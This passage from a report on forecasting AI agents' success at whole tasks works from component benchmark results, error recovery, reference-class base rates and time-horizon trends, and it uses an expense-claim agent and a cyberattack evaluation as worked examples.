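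| Starliner | Flight software tested in segments, by 2019 | Reached the space station, 2022 | More than two years | Untested interfaces, then stuck valves |
| Webb telescope | Ten new technologies at readiness level 6, 2007 | Launched, 2021 | 7.5 years late | Poor budgeting, then assembly errors |
| Programming | Some short functions, 2021 | Agents translated Bun under one engineer, 2026 | 5 years | Automatic checks kept the lag short |
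| Fruit-fly analysis | Five of seven stages, 2026 | No run succeeded | Complete failure | Two missing parts, and weaker work in the long job |
| Robot reasoning and movement | 52.7% and 39.0% on separate tasks, 2026 | 12.0% on combined tasks | 8.5 points below the product estimate | Mostly failed movements |
| Cyberattacks | 73% on expert exercises, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attacks on a whole simulated network, same month | No measurable lag | Agents could see errors and retry |
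| Virus laboratory work | Expert-level written answers, 2025 | No measurable help to beginners, 2025 | 15 points below the forecast gain | Beginners had to do the work by hand |

An average of these lags would mean little. The lags for driving and programming both start before all the components existed, and many of the cases are on record because something went wrong.

### What recurs and what shortens the wait

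Many of the failures began when a component ran under conditions that its tests had left out. Ariane's inertial unit flew a faster trajectory, Starliner's software read the wrong time, and household robots started a grasp from too far away. People had also supplied some of the missing ability, with operators locating objects for the disaster robots and researchers providing the laboratory and materials for the beginners. Once an error got through, the system seldom corrected it in time.

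The waits were shorter where developers could tolerate frequent failures. In *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost about $25, whereas Boeing needed more than two years to fly Starliner again. Expensive or dangerous mistakes slow learning further, as they did for driverless cars.

Physical hardware tends to make trials expensive, feedback slow and errors permanent, all together. The fruit-fly pipeline helps to separate these factors because all its stages were software. In keypoint tracking, Horstmann and colleagues gave the agents labeled data and a score to improve. In every trial with more than one version, the submitted version beat the first. In body tracking, the agents had no score, and in four of the eight trials with more than one version, they submitted something worse than their first attempt. Body tracking may be harder,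 but easy retries clearly weren't enough when the agents couldn't tell which attempt was best.

### An estimating procedure

An evaluator or forecaster who has only component results can turn them into an estimate in seven steps:

1. Define the whole task: where it starts, what counts as finished, what help the system may have, and how often it has to succeed.
2. List the parts and the interfaces. For each interface, write down what the next part needs in order to start. Include demands that run through the entire job, such as remembering an instruction.
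3. Find out who ran each component test, how many times, and with what help.
4. Calculate the product estimate, and the lowest and highest success rates that the same scores allow.
5. Adjust for composition gaps measured on similar tasks.
6. Compare the result with a base rate, the record of similar jobs or projects.
7. Run the whole task and update the estimate.

Suppose a firm wants an agent to process expense claims without help and get 90% of them right. The agent has to read the claim, check it against company policy, enter the bill, match it to a bank record and pay it. In separate tests, it succeeds at these stages 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 90% of the time.

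The product estimate is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 52%. The failure rates add up to 60%, so the success rate for the whole job could be as low as 40% if no two stages failed on the same claim. It could be at most 80%, because matching the bank record fails on 20% of claims. Even without applying a discount, the firm knows the agent will miss the 90% target unless it gets better at matching or repairs some of its errors.

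The margin of error on the 52% also depends on the number of tests. It is about 19 points either way with 20 tests per stage, and about 6 points with 200. More tests don't help if the testers tidied the inputs without reporting it, since the agent will have to work without that help.

### Why one borrowed ratio is weak evidence

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 12.0% of Huang and colleagues' combined tasks, about 0.59 times the product estimate of 20.5%. If the same ratio held for the expense agent, it would succeed on about 31% of claims.

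This is below the supposed minimum of 40%, which implies that at least one stage works worse in the full job than alone.

The 31% estimate is also very uncertain. Huang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 8.8% to 16.2% for the combined tasks, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.79 and the estimate anywhere from 22% to 41%. That interval accounts only for chance variation in the attempts. The choice of tasks makes a much larger difference, as the table shows.

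| Where the ratio comes from | Observed success ÷ product estimate | Applied to 52% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, all combined tasks | 0.59 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra, easy versions only | 0.92 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hard versions only | 0.20 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra, assembling meals from a conveyor belt | 1.8 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, chains of 20 linked software tasks | 2.1 | over 100% |

For the meal row, the apparent parts are remembering food orders, which the model did successfully 43% of the time, and picking items off a conveyor, which it did 77% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 33%, but the model assembled the meals in 60% of attempts, a higher success rate than it had on remembering orders alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that a combined task is not simply two separate tasks joined together, and that a low combined score isn't enough to show that composition caused the failures.

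The ratio can also change with chain length. When Wan and colleagues pooled results across their models, the product estimate and the observed success rate were both about 84% for chains of two software tasks. For chains of 20 tasks, the product estimate was 41%, but the models completed 74%, though lenient grading explains some of that difference.

Length raises another problem for the expense agent. Huang and colleagues' product has two parts and one interface, whereas the expense job has five stages and four interfaces. If the loss occurs at each interface, the ratio applies four times:

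0.52 × 0.59⁴ ≈ 6%

The same experiment therefore supports 31% or 6%, depending on an assumption that it did not test.

Failure rates for particular types of stage are also hard to apply from one test to another. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tested agents that write code to control robots and ranked the types of stage by how often agents failed at them. A ranking made with one test suite left out correctly ordered only 55% of 313 pairs of types in that suite, when guessing would get about half right. Which agent was making the attempt predicted failure better than the type of stage did. For the expense job, tests of the same agent on other office work may therefore be more informative than tests of a different agent on bill entry.

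If no closer evidence is available, roughly 10% to 50% would be a reasonable range for the expense agent, and 31% would be a defensible middle estimate.

### How recovery changes the estimate

The table shows how repairing errors at every stage would raise the 52% product estimate, if the agent never spoiled correct work.

| Share of errors repaired | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
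| 15% | 58% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 89% |

Dastidar's test of a commercial business agent implies the 15% rate. Even at 80%, the expense agent would narrowly miss the firm's target.

Component tests can still greatly underestimate how well agents do the whole job, because agents can recover from errors. *Imaging-101* (2026) asked coding agents to reconstruct images from scientific measurements. It tested planning and individual program modules separately, then had the agents do the whole job. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

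| Component results | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Plan and modules both correct | 5 of 7 |
| Plan correct, modules failed | 8 of 22 |
| Plan wrong, modules correct | 1 of 6 |
| Both wrong | 3 of 22 |

The agent had a correct plan for 51% of the tasks and correct modules for 23%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated completion rate of 12%, but the agent completed 30%. In 12 of its 17 successes, it had failed at least one of the component tests. During the full job, it could use explicit signals, such as error messages about mismatched data or visibly poor reconstructions, to fix its work. The groups of tasks are small, and the agent failed two of the seven tasks for which it had both components correct.

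Albayaydh and colleagues suggest that agents' long runs fail faster than a constant error rate would imply, because agents recover poorly from errors. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern on METR's software tasks, where a faulty program often fails visibly. An expense agent gets fewer signs of error, because a bill with the wrong date looks normal.

A forecaster should also avoid applying the 0.59 ratio to the 73% in the recovery table, because that would count recovery twice for the expense agent. GPT-6 Astra could already retry failed movements in the combined tasks, so the ratio includes whatever recovery it managed.

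### Base rates from similar projects

A list of parts leaves out the problems nobody anticipated, but the total effort of a finished project includes them. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, makes this argument in slides for software managers. It recommends breaking a job into parts for planning, but warns that doing so may increase optimism and the illusion of control.

*Reference class forecasting* instead starts from finished projects similar to the new one. The forecaster looks at the spread of their results and assumes that the new project's result will fall within it. Flyvbjerg sets out the method in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, after a study of inaccurate demand forecasts for public works.

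The spread of cost overruns can matter more than the average. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013) analyzed 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*. The average project cost 27% more than planned, but one in six overran by an average of 200%. The other five-sixths must have finished about 8% under budget on average, so a manager who added 27% to every budget would usually add too much and occasionally far too little.

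In another analysis, Flyvbjerg found that these overruns follow a power law, in which extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve. Interdependent components may be one reason, since a fault in one can cause problems in others. If spacecraft delays follow a similar distribution, the 43% margin that Dubos and colleagues calculated with a bell curve is too small for the worst programs.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues caution in *Reference class forecasting* that the method's validity and limits remain open questions. Anyone using it must also decide which projects count as similar, which is difficult when the project is an AI agent. The expense job resembles both the business tasks in SaaS-Bench, where the best model completed 3.8%, and hospital office work, where models completed up to 52%. It could also be compared with research tasks. In older results reported in *Qiushi Engine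 on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), agents completed up to about 70% of the steps on average, but no agent completed more than 3% of the full tasks.

Newer models would probably do better on all three. The hospital tests are the closest match for a five-stage job, because SaaS-Bench tasks typically have 10 to 20 checkpoints. The hospital results are compatible with 31% but give the firm no reason to expect 90%.

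### Updating on the first full runs

A few runs of the whole task soon become better evidence than any borrowed ratio. One simple way to combine them is to treat the earlier estimate as if it came from a certain number of trials:

updated estimate = (w × e + s) / (w + n)

Here e is the earlier estimate, w is the number of trials it counts as, and s is the number of successes in n real runs. Since the 31% estimate rests on such weak evidence, the firm might count it as ten trials. A first real run would then raise it to 37% if it succeeded, or lower it to 28% if it failed. After ten runs, the estimate would be about 50% with seven successes and about 20% with one.

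The firm should also record where each run ended. In 65% of the *Embodied First Exam* tests that had a single most common failure stage, that stage was the first, and a run that fails there doesn't test the later ones. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a similar problem with security agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly never got far enough in a task to have anything to reuse, which made it look bad at reusing what it had obtained earlier. Starting some runs at later stages, with inputs known to be correct, would test those stages.

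Showing high reliability takes many more runs. The firm would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the agent gets at least 90% of claims right, and 299 to be equally confident of 99%. METR (2026) similarly estimates that measuring time horizons at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. If the tasks are too alike, they may leave out the kind that the agent would fail in real use.

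### Turning a shortfall into months

For software tasks, a forecaster can convert a shortfall in length into time:

wait = doubling time × log₂(task length / current time horizon)

A task four times as long as the current horizon is two doublings away. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the wait is 7.2 months if the trend holds and the task resembles those METR measured. A model would then complete the task half the time. The table shows how much the wait depends on these conditions.

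| Assumption | Wait |
|---|---|
| 50% success on a task like METR's | 7.2 months |
| The same, if the true horizon is 2.3 times longer | 2.9 months |
| The same, if the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 11.5 months |
| 80% success on a task like METR's | about 16 months |
| 80% success on work like OpenAI's own research | about 34 months |

ErnestScribbler estimates that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, and the 16-month figure rests on the assumption of a success curve shaped like GPT-5's.

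For the last row, Naam compared horizons at 80% success for the same models and found that estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. Closing that gap would take about five more doublings, or 18 months. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts, which would lengthen the wait. However, impossible tasks may have made OpenAI's horizon look too short.

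A rough check supports part of Naam's concern. With a success curve like GPT-5's, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 85% of three-hour tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. The agents may have had shorter horizons than the best public model, but even with a ten-hour horizon they should have completed more than 70%.

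Some doublings of task length are also harder than others, as Fithian found for short tasks. The same may be true of the very long tasks that METR has barely begun to measure.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and allow too much time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR employee's forecasts that already seemed much too conservative after a month. At the time of the forecasts, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the earlier trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours, though on different tasks.

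The length formula doesn't apply directly to the expense job, which takes a person only minutes. The firm is waiting for error rates to fall, and possibly for interfaces to improve, so it would need to know how fast each is happening.

### The same estimate, different decisions

If an evaluator arrives at 31% for a five-stage cyberattack, as the firm did for its expense claims, both should report 31% with the same wide range. But they should act on it differently, because their mistakes have different consequences.

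If the agent saves the firm $10 on each correct claim and costs it $20 on each wrong one, it has to succeed on more than two-thirds of claims to pay for itself. At a 31% success rate, the firm would lose almost $11 per claim on average. It should keep the agent in testing, or have a person check every payment if that is cheap enough.

Suppose the attack would cause $100 million of damage if it succeeded, and safeguards able to prevent it cost $2 million. If someone is sure to try the attack, the safeguards are worth buying whenever its chance of success is above 2%. The discounted estimates of 10% and 6% are both above that threshold, as is 31%, so there is little point in delaying the safeguards to settle which discount is right.

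Repeated attempts widen the difference. At a 31% success rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas the firm has a 0.3% chance of getting five claims in a row right. The firm should also discount a test in which a person rescued the agent, because it wants to process claims without that person, but the evaluator should take the same test seriously, because an attacker could provide the same help.

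The evaluator often can't run the full trial that completes the procedure, because it could do harm. The estimate then stays uncertain for longer, and the evaluator should plan for the dangerous end of the range. If an attack is four times as long as the current horizon, that means testing again within three months rather than waiting seven. A company that plans to sell an agent for equally long tasks, and needs it to succeed 80% of the time, should have enough money to last at least 16 months.
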